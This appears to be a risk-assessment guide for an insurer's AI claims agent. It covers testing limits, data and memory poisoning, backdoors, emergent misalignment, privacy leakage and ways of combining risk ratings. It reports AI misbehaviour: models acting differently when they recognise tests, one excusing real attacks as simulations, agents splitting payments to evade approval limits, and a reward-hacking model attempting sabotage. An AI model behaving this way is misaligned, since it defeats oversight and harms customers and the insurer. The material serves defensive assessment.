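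| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

The true number could be zero, but an assessor who writes "no unauthorised actions found" in the risk register should add that the result is consistent with up to about 100 a month. If one of the 300 tests had failed, the limit would rise to about 1.6%, or 160 claims a month.

The rule assumes that the tests are independent and resemble the claims the agent will handle. Ten small variations on each of 30 claims provide much less information than 300 different claims.

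The insurer should also choose test claims that give the agent an opportunity to break the rule in question. In this example, the agent has a reason to split a payment only if the claim is worth more than $1,000, and 3% of claims are that large. A random sample of 300 claims would include about nine of them. If the agent split none of those nine payments, it could still be splitting payments on up to 28% of large claims, or about 85 a month. If the insurer instead tested 300 large claims and found no splitting, the limit would be 1%, or three a month.

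### When a model recognises a test

Even this limit depends on the agent treating a test claim like a real one. Some models can detect signs that they are being tested and act differently, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Such signs might include a customer named "John Sample" or a photograph that the agent has already seen in other claims.

Suppose the agent recognises 240 of the 300 tests as tests and follows every rule in those. Only the other 60 show how it behaves on real claims. The rule of three then gives an upper limit of 3 ÷ 60, or 5%, which is 500 claims a month instead of 100. If the agent recognised every test, the results would set no limit on what it does with real customers. The insurer usually doesn't know how many tests the agent recognised, so it can't correct the figure this way.

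AISI names this as the main limitation of its simulated tests of Astra, and it also makes evidence that models are improving harder to interpret. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about why newer models behaved better than Mythos 5. The newer models could have been trained better, or they could have recognised the evaluation. An insurer that upgrades to a newer model because of its test results would want to know which explanation is correct.

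A model may also mistake a real environment for a simulation and do things it would otherwise avoid, because it believes nobody will get hurt. Mythos 5 often described real targets as simulated in its reasoning, although AISI's experiments suggest this was more an excuse to continue than a sincere mistake.

The insurer can make its tests harder to recognise by copying real closed claims, changing the names and dates, and mixing them into the normal queue. It can also search the agent's written reasoning for words such as "test" or "simulation", but the agent may recognise a test without writing this down.

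Checks on real claims avoid much of the problem. Every night, a simple program could add up the payments on each claim from the bank's records and flag any total above $1,000 that no handler had approved. If a month's 10,000 claims produced no flags, the rule of three would put the upper bound at about three split payments a month. Better still, the payment software could apply the $1,000 limit to each claim's total, so the agent couldn't get round it by splitting payments, whether or not it recognised a test.

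Both measures work only for rules the insurer has thought of. AISI calls finding kinds of failure that earlier models have not shown an urgent and open technical question. Until there is a better method, someone at the insurer should read the full record of a few dozen randomly chosen claims each month and look for anything the agent did that the task didn't require.

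## Learning risk: poisoned data, private data and the effects of retraining

Test results apply only to the version of the claims agent that the insurer tested. Every quarter the insurer retrains the agent on its own past decisions, and between retrainings the agent adds to its notes on customers. The retraining and the new notes can both change what the agent does, even if nobody edits its instructions or code. They can also expose customers' data, because a model may repeat parts of what it learned.

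### What the agent learns from

A language model learns in stages. In pre-training, the supplier trains it to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, much of it from the web. In fine-tuning, the supplier or a customer trains it further on a smaller set of examples of the task. Feedback, such as a successful appeal, supplies corrections for the next round of training. Stored memory changes what the agent reads before it decides, without changing the model's parameters.

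| Stage | The claims agent's data | Who controls the data | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Web pages, books and other text | The supplier | The text contains planted falsehoods, or private passages that the model memorises |
| Fine-tuning | 30,000 past claims each quarter | The insurer | Wrong decisions and undetected frauds serve as correct answers |
| Feedback | Appeals and handlers' corrections | Customers and handlers | Customers report underpayments but rarely overpayments |
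| Stored memory | Notes on customers | The agent, and indirectly anyone who writes to it | A false note affects every later claim by that customer |

The insurer can inspect everything except the pre-training data. For that, joint guidance from US, UK, Australian and New Zealand agencies (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2025) recommends asking the developer to certify that its training data contained no known compromised material. The certificate is useful, but it can't rule out poisoning that the developer didn't detect.

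In its list of AI risks, Google assigns responsibility for data poisoning to "model creators", which it defines as those who train or develop models, including for their own use. An insurer that fine-tunes a model fits that definition, so it can't leave data poisoning entirely to its supplier.

### Wrong decisions that become training examples

After the mix of claims changed in the earlier example, the agent made 530 wrong decisions a month. The insurer retrains it on three months of decisions, and training treats each decision as the correct answer, or label, for that claim:

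530 × 3 = 1,590 wrong labels among 30,000, or 5.3%

The harm these labels do depends on their pattern. If the agent pays too much about as often as it pays too little on similar claims, the errors partly cancel out in training. If it always mistakes old stains for new damage, all the labels for such claims contain the same mistake, and the new version will probably repeat it.

Appeals reduce the number of wrong labels, but they can make the remaining errors more one-sided. Suppose 300 of the 530 wrong decisions each month pay too much, and the other 230 pay too little or refuse a valid claim. If customers successfully appeal against 100 of the 230, the quarter's wrong labels fall from 1,590 to 1,290, but the share that are overpayments rises from 57% to 70%.

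An error can also grow from one version to the next. If each new version were trained on the previous version's payments and overpaid by another 2%, payments would be 8.2% too high after four retrainings, costing the insurer about $330,000 a month. Real errors may grow faster or disappear, so the insurer has to measure them.

Testing won't reveal the problem if the test claims come from the same records. If the insurer sets aside some of the 30,000 claims as a test, a new version that copied every old mistake would score 100%, while one that decided every claim correctly would score only about 94.7%, so the insurer would release the worse version. The insurer needs a separate set of test claims that experienced handlers have decided for themselves.

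Correcting the labels takes more work than measuring how many are wrong. A random check of 1,000 claims a month finds about 53 errors, which would leave about 1,430 wrong labels at the end of the quarter. Complex claims are a better target, because they account for 300 of the 530 monthly errors but only 2,000 of the 10,000 claims. Checking all of them would take about 330 hours a month and, if handlers found every error, leave 690 wrong labels. Giving the complex claims to handlers in the first place would take a similar amount of time and would also prevent the wrong payments.

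### How much poison an attack needs

Wrong labels can also be deliberate. In data poisoning, the attacker may want to make the system less accurate in general or to install a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. A model with a backdoor therefore passes ordinary tests. For example, fraudsters might get the agent to pay many small claims that share an unusual phrase. If those claims entered the training data, the next version might learn to associate the phrase with approval.

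Earlier research assumed that an attacker needed to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison. In October 2025, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They trained 72 models, including repeat runs and variations in the amount of clean text, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They gave larger models proportionally more clean text and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to create a backdoor, which made a model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

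The attack's success depended much more on the number of poisoned documents than on their share of the training data. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training data.

The researchers found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where they taught models to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. For a given number of poisoned examples, increasing the clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack. This result is more relevant to the insurer, because it fine-tunes its model and outsiders write the claims.

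Anthropic says it is unclear whether the study's pattern holds for models above 13 billion parameters or for more complex behaviours, such as writing code with hidden weaknesses. The researchers didn't test whether backdoors from pre-training survive realistic safety training. Further training on clean data gradually weakened one backdoor. An assessor should therefore not treat 250 as a threshold for the claims agent. The finding still shows that a rule such as "accept the data if less than 1% looks suspicious" is unsafe, since 250 records would be only 0.8% of the insurer's 30,000.

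The share still matters for general accuracy. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted part of the pre-training data and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. The loss of quality approximately followed a power law:

loss of quality ≈ C × (share of poisoned data)ᵃ

Halving the share would halve the damage if the exponent a were 1, and cut it to a quarter if a were 2. The fitted exponent wasn't a whole number, and both it and C changed with model size and training length. The insurer therefore can't use these values to predict the damage from its 5.3% of wrong labels.

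Poisoned text also has to get into the training data, and most studies assume it does. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) simulated planting comments on stored copies of web pages to estimate how often the comments would get into the data. About 3.4% of pages had comment sections, 71.9% of the planted comments survived text extraction, and 5.5% of those survived the filters developers use to remove poor material. The attack would therefore succeed on about 0.13% of pages. At that rate, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 comments into the data, which the researchers consider feasible with automated posting.

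They also trained models on planted text that favoured one company over another. The models learned the preference, but later instruction tuning, which teaches a model to respond to users' requests, weakened it. The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, and one with 709 million parameters kept less than 15%. The result is only mildly reassuring about the supplier's model, because these models are small by current standards and the planted preference was simple.

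The insurer's own retraining data has far fewer filters. Every paid claim may enter it, so a fraudster can poison the data just by getting claims paid. The agencies' guidance suggests that gradual changes in accuracy probably indicate drift, and abrupt ones an attack. This is a reasonable first guess, but a patient fraudster could add a few claims a week, and a retrained model can change abruptly without an attack. The insurer should examine the claims themselves, for example by searching for groups that share a bank account, a phone number, an invoice template or an odd phrase.

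### Poisoned memory

An attacker who can't influence the training data may still influence the agent's notes. Suppose an email in January contains a hidden sentence telling the agent to record that the customer's invoices need no checking. The agent pays January's claim correctly, so nobody investigates. In June it rereads the note and pays a false claim. This attack, called memory poisoning, is harder to trace because the cause and the loss can be months apart.

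Businesses already attempt something similar. In February, Microsoft (2026) reported finding 50 distinct prompts, from 31 companies, in links to AI assistants that it had examined in email traffic over 60 days. The prompts tried to make an assistant remember a company as, for example, a trusted source, and many were behind buttons that offered to summarise a page. All the companies were legitimate businesses seeking promotion. Microsoft counted attempts and says their effectiveness varied between assistants, so the figures don't show how many memories changed. Although Microsoft sells security products, its examples show that memory poisoning isn't limited to skilled criminals.

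In June, Microsoft (2026) published principles for protecting memory that translate well to the insurer's notes:

- Every note should record which email, document or decision it came from, and the agent should store only what it needs for handling claims.
- Ordinary software should control which notes the agent can open, because an instruction to the model is not a reliable barrier.
- The agent should treat an old note as a claim to check again. A note that says "invoice verified in January" is no evidence about an invoice from June.
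- A log should show when a note changed and which later decisions used it.
- Customers should be able to see and correct what the notes say about them. Microsoft recommends this for users of its assistants, and it matters at least as much to someone whom a note wrongly accuses of fraud.

Deleting a bad note may not be enough if the insurer has since retrained the agent on decisions based on that note, because the error may have passed into the model. The insurer would then have to correct those decisions, remove them from the training data and possibly return to an earlier version of the model.

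### Narrow training with broad effects

Retraining the agent on insurance claims could also change behaviour that seems unrelated to claims. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant gave users code with security weaknesses without warning them. The resulting model also behaved badly in conversations that had nothing to do with code, for example by giving dangerous advice or saying that AI should rule over humans. On eight selected questions, it gave such answers about 20% of the time, while the original model gave none.

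When the researchers changed the examples so that users asked for insecure code for a security class, the effect disappeared. The code was just as insecure, so the code alone can't explain the effect. The model seems to have learned something more general from examples of an assistant secretly harming the person it was supposed to be helping.

Later work found the effect in other subjects and in much smaller models. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) produced it by fine-tuning models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice, in models with as few as 500 million parameters. The version of Betley and colleagues' study published in *Nature* in January 2026 reports misaligned answers in up to 50% of cases for some models.

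Learning to cheat in training can have the same effect. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic studied a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks and then behaved badly in other ways, including attempting sabotage. Ordinary safety training made it behave well in conversations, but some of the bad behaviour remained when it worked as an agent. An insurer that tests a retrained agent only by chatting with it could miss such behaviour.

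None of these experiments used data closely resembling the insurer's, in which the wrong labels are mostly honest mistakes among many more correct decisions. Nobody has shown that such a mixture causes emergent misalignment. Claims where the agent split a payment to avoid approval are more worrying, because keeping them as successful examples would reward the agent for bypassing a control. The insurer should remove them even if the customer received the right total.

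The damage may be reversible. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI restored a model's normal behaviour by fine-tuning it on a few hundred harmless examples. The researchers already knew their models were misaligned, so the insurer still needs tests to detect the problem.

### What a model can reveal about its training data

A model can leak private information in two ways. In memorisation, it stores a training passage closely enough that it may later repeat it. Membership inference can reveal that a record was in the training data even if the model never repeats the record. For example, if a model was trained on insurance claims, someone might learn that a neighbour had made one.

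Models from major companies can repeat very long passages. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four such models in August and September 2025. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced 76.8% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* almost word for word, and xAI's Grok 3 reproduced 70.3%. The researchers did not have to bypass any safeguards in either model. Most of their experiments on other books recovered 10% or less. A famous novel probably appears in the training data many times, at least in part, so these percentages are weak evidence of how likely a model is to repeat one customer's email.

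A model that completes a passage correctly hasn't always memorised it. It might correctly continue a letter that begins "We are sorry to inform you that" without having seen it, because so many letters continue the same way. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*. They gave a model the beginnings of Wikipedia passages from its training data, and it produced the next ten tokens (words or parts of words) exactly for 7.54% of them. For similar passages written after its training ended, which it couldn't have memorised, the figure was about 1.84%. Predictable wording could therefore explain about 24% of the apparent memorisation.

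The insurer can make the same comparison by giving the agent the openings of 500 customer emails from the training data and 500 similar emails from after the last retraining. If the agent completes 40 of the first group exactly and 10 of the second, it probably memorised about 30 of the 40. To claim that the agent memorised one particular email, with a false-positive rate of at most 1%, the insurer could compare that email with 99 similar ones from outside the training data. The agent would have to give the email's true ending a higher probability than it gives the ending of any of the 99.

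If the email fails this test, the model may still have memorised it. Cooper and colleagues found evidence of memorisation in passages that a model was too unlikely to produce for ordinary sampling to extract them. Another prompt might also get a different result.

Membership inference seems to be harder, at least for pre-trained models. A strong attack trains many similar models, some with the record and some without, to learn how a model responds to text it was trained on. Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, tested this attack on models with up to 1 billion parameters. It could succeed, but in practical settings its area under the curve stayed below 0.7, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The insurer shouldn't rely on that figure, because a few records can be much more exposed than the average,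 and a model fine-tuned on only 30,000 claims may memorize each one more strongly.

### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy limits how much any single record can affect the result of training. Developers usually achieve this by capping each record's influence on the model and adding random noise. Suppose two sets of training data are identical except that only one contains a particular customer's claim. For any set of possible results, the guarantee requires:

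probability with the claim ≤ e^ε × probability without it + δ

The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection, with smaller values being stronger, and δ (delta) is a small allowance for failure. An attacker's verdict that "this claim was in the data" depends on the trained model, so the same limit applies to that verdict:

true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

The true-positive rate is the share of claims in the training data that the attacker correctly identifies as being there. The false-positive rate is the share of claims outside the training data that the attacker wrongly identifies as being in it. The figures in the table apply when the false-positive rate is 0.1% and δ is small enough to ignore.

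| ε | Highest possible true-positive rate |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11% |
| 1 | 0.27% |
| 3 | 2.0% |
| 5 | 14.8% |
| 8 | Almost 100% |

Suppose an attacker tests 10,000 claims, of which 1,000 were in the training data. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the attacker wrongly identifies about 9 of the other 9,000 as training data. At ε = 1, the attacker correctly identifies at most about 3 of the 1,000 on average, so most of the identifications are wrong. At ε = 8, the formula gives a limit of 298%, which has no effect because a rate cannot exceed 100%. A second limit, on the records an attacker misses, still allows a true-positive rate of 99.97%.

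These are worst-case limits, and a real attack on a model with ε = 8 might fall far short of them. But the insurer would need to show that by testing, because the guarantee gives almost no protection at that level.

An assessor should also ask what counts as one record. If ε = 1 applies to each claim and a customer has made five, the guarantee for that customer weakens to ε = 5. The highest true-positive rate then rises from 0.27% to 14.8%.

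Stronger protection requires more noise, which usually makes the model less accurate, particularly for unusual claims. The protection also covers only the training in which the insurer uses it, so the agent could still disclose a record it looks up in the customer database or reads in its notes. Leaving names, bank details and medical information out of the training data is simpler and should come first, although the remaining details may still identify someone.

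### Checks before and after retraining

The agencies' guidance calls for new validation whenever new data or user feedback enters a model, so the insurer needs a routine it can repeat every quarter. Before retraining, it should:

- record where each label came from, such as the agent alone, a handler, an appeal or a fraud investigation, and have handlers check the types of claim with the most errors;
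- remove suspected fraud, payments that got round a control and decisions based on notes it has since corrected;
- search for duplicates and for suspicious groups of similar claims;
- remove personal details that the model doesn't need;
- store a fixed copy of the data with a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anybody alters the data;
- decide what results the new version must achieve, before anyone sees how it performs.

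After retraining, the insurer should run the old and new versions on the same test claims, which neither version has trained on. Suppose the old version gets 53 of 1,000 claims wrong and the new one gets 45 wrong. The new version may have corrected 34 of the old errors and made 26 new ones. With 60 changes, chance alone could easily produce a difference of eight, so the lower error count is only weak evidence of improvement. Someone should also read the 26 new errors, since they might all involve the same kind of damage or the same district.

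The insurer should also repeat the tests for hijacking, unauthorised actions and memorisation. The old results don't carry over to the new version, even if the previous one passed 300 tests of its payment limit. Some tests should have the agent use its tools, with simulated payments, in situations unrelated to the new training data.

The new version can then decide live claims alongside the old one for a week or two without paying them. If the results are acceptable, the insurer can give it a small share of real claims and increase the share gradually. The insurer should keep the old version available and a copy of the notes from before the change, because restoring the old model won't remove what the new one has written.

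## Combining the findings into one rating

The insurer's findings on the claims agent come in different units, such as an error rate, a chance of successful hijacking and an upper limit on unauthorised actions. Managers deciding about the agent will probably ask for a single rating. The assessor can produce one by averaging scores, taking the worst score, multiplying likelihood and impact ratings, or estimating the loss from each scenario. The same findings can come out as low risk under one method and high risk under another.

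### Averaging and taking the worst score

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) scores an agent as 1 (low), 2 (medium) or 3 (high) on each of twelve dimensions. The table shows the criteria for a 3. It also compares the paper's scores for a typical "transaction agent" (a category that includes agents handling payments and claims) with illustrative scores for the insurer's agent.

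| Dimension | What scores 3 | Typical transaction agent | Claims agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | No oversight while the agent works | 2 | 3 |
| Decision scope | Decisions for the whole enterprise | 1 | 2 |
| Temporal coupling | Continuous feedback loops | 1 | 2 |
| Action authority | Full power to carry out transactions | 1 | 3 |
| System reach | Systems in other domains or companies | 1 | 2 |
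| Blast radius | Harm across the enterprise or to the public | 1 | 3 |
| Persistence | Long-term memory | 2 | 3 |
| Reversibility | Irreversible or cascading actions | 1 | 2 |
| Control authority | Command of a fleet of other agents | 1 | 1 |
| Data sensitivity | Regulated or especially valuable data | 2 | 3 |
| Aggregation risk | Combining data across sessions or inferring new facts | 1 | 3 |
| Data egress paths | External routes by which data can leave | 1 | 3 |
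| Average | | 1.25 | 2.5 |

Suppose the insurer also has a tool that only summarises medical reports for its staff. It scores 3 for data sensitivity and 1 on the other eleven dimensions, so its average is 14 ÷ 12, or 1.17, which is close to the lowest possible rating. Under the TrustX rule, however, a single 3 puts the whole system in the high-risk tier. Liu and colleagues argue that no number of low-risk properties should offset a high-risk one. That makes sense here, because the tool's inability to make payments wouldn't help patients whose medical records it leaked.

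Quite different systems can have the same average. A typical question-answering assistant in the paper also averages 1.17, but from two scores of 2, and the rule places it in the medium tier. The average never changes the tier, although according to the paper it helps to separate medium risk from low. A system is low risk only if every score is 1, and an average of 1.5 or more requires at least one higher score, which already rules out the low tier.

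The worst-score rule is expensive, because it classes so many systems as high risk. Of the seven typical agents in the paper, four are high risk and none is low. Even a tool that suggests code, and changes nothing until a programmer accepts the suggestion, is medium. The number of dimensions makes this likely. If a system had a 10% chance of scoring 3 on each dimension, independently, the chance of at least one 3 would be:

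1 − 0.9¹² = 72%

A firm with 40 such systems would class about 29 as high risk. Real scores tend to rise together, which would reduce the number of high-risk systems, but adding a dimension can never reduce it. The recommended controls for the high tier include outside validation, continuous monitoring and reporting to regulators, and the board may have to approve the system. A firm that tries to do all this for 29 systems will have less time for the few that could do the most damage, and it can't identify those few from the tier alone.

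The rule also gives little credit for improvement. The claims agent has seven scores of 3. If the insurer reduced six of them to 2, the average would fall from 2.5 to 2.0, but the agent would stay in the high tier. Liu and colleagues reply that strict rules encourage better design in the long run, because developers find out early which properties need safeguards. They don't test whether high-tier systems cause more harm than others, so the tier is a guide to which controls they recommend rather than a measure of danger.

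A single score can also change the overall rating. The paper gives its typical transaction agent a 1 for action authority, although it describes these agents as carrying out payments and its rubric assigns a 3 to full transaction authority. A 3 would move the agent from medium to high risk. An insurer that copied the paper's example instead of scoring its own agent would choose weaker controls.

One compromise is to report the average together with a measure of how uneven the scores are, as Satta Chiris and Mishra do. Their formulas use scores from 0 to 1. If ratings of 1, 2 and 3 become 0, 0.5 and 1, with equal weights, the medical-report tool and the question-answering assistant both average 8 out of 100. The two systems' concentration figures, which rise when a few scores stand out, are 55 and 37 respectively. When the average is low but the scores are uneven, they recommend reviewing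 the outliers. This only works if somebody looks at both numbers, because the paper's sample thresholds would automatically approve anything averaging below 30.

Adding scores instead of averaging them causes a different problem, because many low scores can outweigh one high score. An agent with twenty tools that only read data might get a higher total than an agent with one tool that moves money. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) caps how much an agent's tools can add to the total, and its formula prevents the number of tools alone from moving an agent into a higher tier.

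### Multiplying ratings in a risk matrix

Many organisations rate likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiply the two. They often display the result as a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood on one side, impact on the other and a colour or rating in each cell.

Multiplying the ratings assumes that a 4 means twice as much as a 2, but the ratings only put risks in order. Wolters Kluwer, a commercial publisher, criticises an example matrix from the UK's aviation regulator because its numbers imply that one combination of likelihood and severity is exactly twice as risky as another.

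The error can make rare disasters in particular rate too low. Suppose each step on both scales represents a tenfold increase. A risk with likelihood 1 and impact 5 is then 100 times less likely than one with likelihood 3 and impact 3, but causes 100 times as much damage, so the two have the same expected loss, or exposure. Multiplying the ratings gives 5 for the rare disaster and 9 for the other risk. On scales like these the assessor should add the ratings, which gives 6 for both.

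Other faults come from the grid itself. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) examined the mathematics and found that a matrix can rate a smaller risk above a larger one. For example, suppose the insurer calls a likelihood high if it is at least 50% a year and a loss high if it is at least $500,000. The matrix rates a risk "high" if both are high, "medium" if only one is, and "low" if neither is.

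| Risk | Chance in a year | Loss | Matrix rating | Expected loss a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A batch of letters cites a clause that doesn't exist | 70% | $50,000 | Medium | $35,000 |
| A faulty database link supplies the wrong policies | 40% | $350,000 | Low | $140,000 |
| A retrained version accepts inflated claims | 10% | $650,000 | Medium | $65,000 |

The faulty link has the largest expected loss but the lowest rating, because it falls just short of both thresholds. The other two risks each pass one threshold easily and are very small on the other scale. An insurer that dealt with medium risks first would spend its money on the letters, which have a quarter of the faulty link's expected loss.

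In this example, the more likely risks cost less. Cox calls matrices "worse than useless" for risks with this pattern, because they can lead to worse decisions than chance. If the insurer tossed a coin to decide whether the faulty link was worse than the letters, it would be right half the time, whereas the matrix is always wrong. The pattern is common because an organisation with frequent and very large losses would have to fix the cause or close.

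Cox also found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of risks (for example, less than 10%). Many of the other pairs land in the same cell or in cells with the same rating. This figure isn't an error rate for real assessments, because real risks aren't random. Part of the analysis of ranking errors also assumes that likelihoods and impacts are independent and evenly spread (Eight to Late blog, 2009).

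A larger grid reduces these problems, but people may not use all of it. JPT, a petroleum-industry magazine, describes a review of 30 industry papers that promoted matrices as good practice. It lists centring bias, the habit of avoiding the highest and lowest ratings, among the known flaws. If assessors use only 2, 3 and 4 on each five-point scale, they use 9 of the grid's 25 cells.

### What matrices are good for

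A lack of data is a weaker reason to use a risk matrix than it seems, because an assessor who puts a risk in the band from 1% to 10% has already made a numerical estimate. The assessor could record that range and keep the information that the cell discards. Defenders of matrices usually also say that they are simple and easy to understand. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) acknowledges the appeal of all three points but argues against matrices.

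The case for using risk matrices in discussion is stronger. Julian Talbot (2018), a risk practitioner, accepts that matrices have many limitations but finds them very effective for getting timely results in a facilitated workshop. Suppose a claims manager rates the theft of customer records as unlikely and a security engineer rates it as likely. Using the matrix may help them discover that the manager was thinking of burglars and the engineer of hijacked agents, even if the final rating is imprecise.

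The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* goes further and describes the matrix as a way to decide which issues to treat first and which need no further consideration for now. Cox's critique applies to this use, because such a screen would drop risks like the faulty database link. The insurer can keep the grid for its workshops, but it should write a likelihood range and a loss range beside each risk and use those to set priorities.

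### Expected loss and extreme loss

Those ranges let the assessor compare scenarios in money. At an average of $400 a claim, the agent's 530 wrong decisions a month would cost $212,000 if the whole payment were misplaced each time. A fraudster who hijacked the agent and got it to pay 5,000 false claims of $1,000 each would cause a loss of $5 million. If there is a 1% chance of that each month, the expected loss is $50,000 a month.

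By expected loss, the wrong decisions are four times worse than mass fraud. But the expected monthly loss of $50,000 from mass fraud is an average over 99 months with no loss and one month with a loss of $5 million. The average loss in the worst 1% of months is therefore a useful second figure.

| Scenario | Expected loss a month | Average loss in the worst 1% of months |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | $212,000 | About $236,000 |
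| Mass payment of false claims | $50,000 | $5 million |

If wrong decisions occur independently, as the figure for them assumes, even a very bad month would have only about 590. The insurer can plan for a loss that steady and cover it from premiums. A $5 million loss is more than the agent normally pays out in a month, and if the insurer has only $3 million in spare funds, it could be unable to pay genuine claims. The chance of at least one such loss is about 11% over a year and 45% over five years, which is too high to ignore.

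The two expected losses also rest on very different evidence, because handlers can estimate the number of wrong decisions from a sample, while the 1% chance of hijacking is largely a guess. If the true chance were above 4.24%, hijacking would have the larger expected loss as well. Two years without an attack wouldn't rule this out, because that record is consistent with a monthly chance of up to about 12%.

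The $212,000, by contrast, may be too high, because many wrong decisions misplace only part of the payment. If the average error were $100, the loss would be $53,000 a month, almost the same as for hijacking. Some errors are also underpayments, where the customer bears the loss, and adding these to the insurer's losses would conceal who was harmed.

The insurer can choose which risk to reduce by comparing what each control would achieve, instead of ranking the totals. Passing all complex claims to handlers would take about 330 hours a month and prevent up to 300 wrong decisions, worth at most $120,000, minus the handlers' own mistakes. With the daily limit of $200,000, a fraudster could take about $67,000 on a typical day, so if the insurer noticed the fraud within three days, it would lose about $200,000 instead of $5 million. The expected loss would fall by $48,000 a month, and the limit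 would cost very little. Cox argues more generally that the categories in a risk matrix can't show how best to spend money on controls, because they include neither the size of the risk reduction nor its cost.

### Findings that share a cause

The insurer might have two checks on suspicious payments that each miss 10% of the bad ones. If the checks fail independently, only 1% of bad payments get past both (10% × 10%).

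Suppose instead that half of each check's misses have a shared cause, which engineers call common-cause failure. For example, a language model and a handler might both rely on a summary that a hijacked agent wrote. Then 5% of bad payments get past both checks because of the false summary. Each check misses another 5% for reasons of its own, and both do so on about 0.25% of bad payments (5% × 5%). The total is about 5.25%, more than five times the figure for independent checks.

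The insurer can't tell from the two 10% rates which figure is right. The joint rate could be anywhere from zero, if the checks never miss the same payments, to 10%, if they always do. The insurer should send the same bad test payments through both checks and count how many get past both. With 400 payments, it would expect about 4 if the checks were independent and 21 if half the misses had a common cause, so the test would distinguish the two cases. The insurer can reduce the overlap by giving the checks different information, such as the original invoice for one and the bank's records for the other.

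Model, integration, autonomy and learning risks can share causes. A large storm can bring an insurer more of the claims that its model judges badly, leave handlers less time for each approval, overload the database link and add more mistakes to the next round of training. An assessor who treats these risks as independent will underestimate how often they occur together.

Suppose four risks each have a 10% chance of costing $100,000 in a month. The total expected loss is $40,000 whether or not the risks are connected, because expected losses can always be added, provided the assessor hasn't counted the same loss twice. But the chance of losing the full $400,000 in one month does depend on whether they are connected. It is 0.01% if the risks are independent and 10% if a single storm causes all four.

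Some risks also trigger others. For example, a note planted in the agent's memory may lead it to recommend a false payment, and a handler may approve the payment because the agent explains it convincingly. Multiplying the separate probabilities of these events would greatly underestimate the combined risk, because each event makes the next more likely.

Organisations with several agents have a further problem because one agent may use another's output. Narayanan and Nagaraj propose keeping a map of these connections and blocking every agent that depends on one that has failed. In a simulated inventory of 17 agents, one failure blocked the six that depended on it and left the other ten running. This result follows from the rule they programmed, so it isn't evidence of how errors spread in practice. The map is still useful because it shows which agents to check when one fails.

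The TrustX framework gives a group of agents the same tier as its riskiest member. This prevents safer agents from lowering the group's rating, but it misses risks that arise only when the agents work together. For example, one agent might summarise emails and another use the summaries to recommend settlements, each with a medium rating. An instruction hidden in an email could survive in the summary and influence the recommendation, even though neither agent failed its own tests.

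### Probabilistic risk assessment for AI

Probabilistic risk assessment accounts for connected events by estimating the chance of a whole sequence. Nuclear engineers, for example, use it to estimate the chance of each chain of failures that could damage a reactor's core. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) developed a version for general-purpose AI systems in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*.

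The assessor works through a list of the system's capabilities, its specialist knowledge, what it can reach, and the parts of society it could affect. For each item, they write scenarios that trace a path from the system to a harm. They can start with a capability and ask what it could lead to, or start with a harm and ask what would have to happen before it. The scenarios cover harm from the system's mistakes and from things it does well, such as carrying out a fraud.

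The assessor then estimates the chance of each step, given that the earlier steps have happened, and multiplies the results. For the mass payment of false claims, the estimates might look like this:

| Step | Chance | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| A fraudster makes a serious attempt during the month | 50% | Judgement |
| The attempt succeeds, if somebody makes it | 40% | Competition results for other agents, assuming about 100 tries |
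| Nobody stops the payments before they reach $5 million, if it succeeds | 5% | Judgement |
| All three | 1% | 50% × 40% × 5% |

The condition in each row can change which figure is right for it. For example, the insurer's usual fraud detection rate would be wrong for the last step, because a fraudster skilled enough to hijack the agent is probably also better than average at avoiding detection.

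Breaking up the scenario makes the estimate easier to challenge, but not necessarily accurate. Suppose the insurer's staff consider anything from 20% to 80% reasonable for the first step, 10% to 70% for the success of an attempt, and 1% to 20% for the failure to stop it. Multiplying the lowest figures gives 0.02% a month, and multiplying the highest gives 11%. The expected loss is then between $1,000 and $560,000. The estimates are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction, but the range shows how little confidence the insurer should have in the original $50,000. Testing how quickly staff notice a burst of false payments would narrow the range for the last step, which is proportionally the widest.

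To avoid false precision, Wisakanto and colleagues use broad bands for likelihood, most covering a factor of ten, and six levels for severity. A table converts each combination into a risk level from 0 to 9. When several people take part, they first make separate estimates, then discuss the reasons for any large differences. The team keeps the highest estimate that remains after the discussion. Each part of the system then receives the highest risk level among its scenarios.

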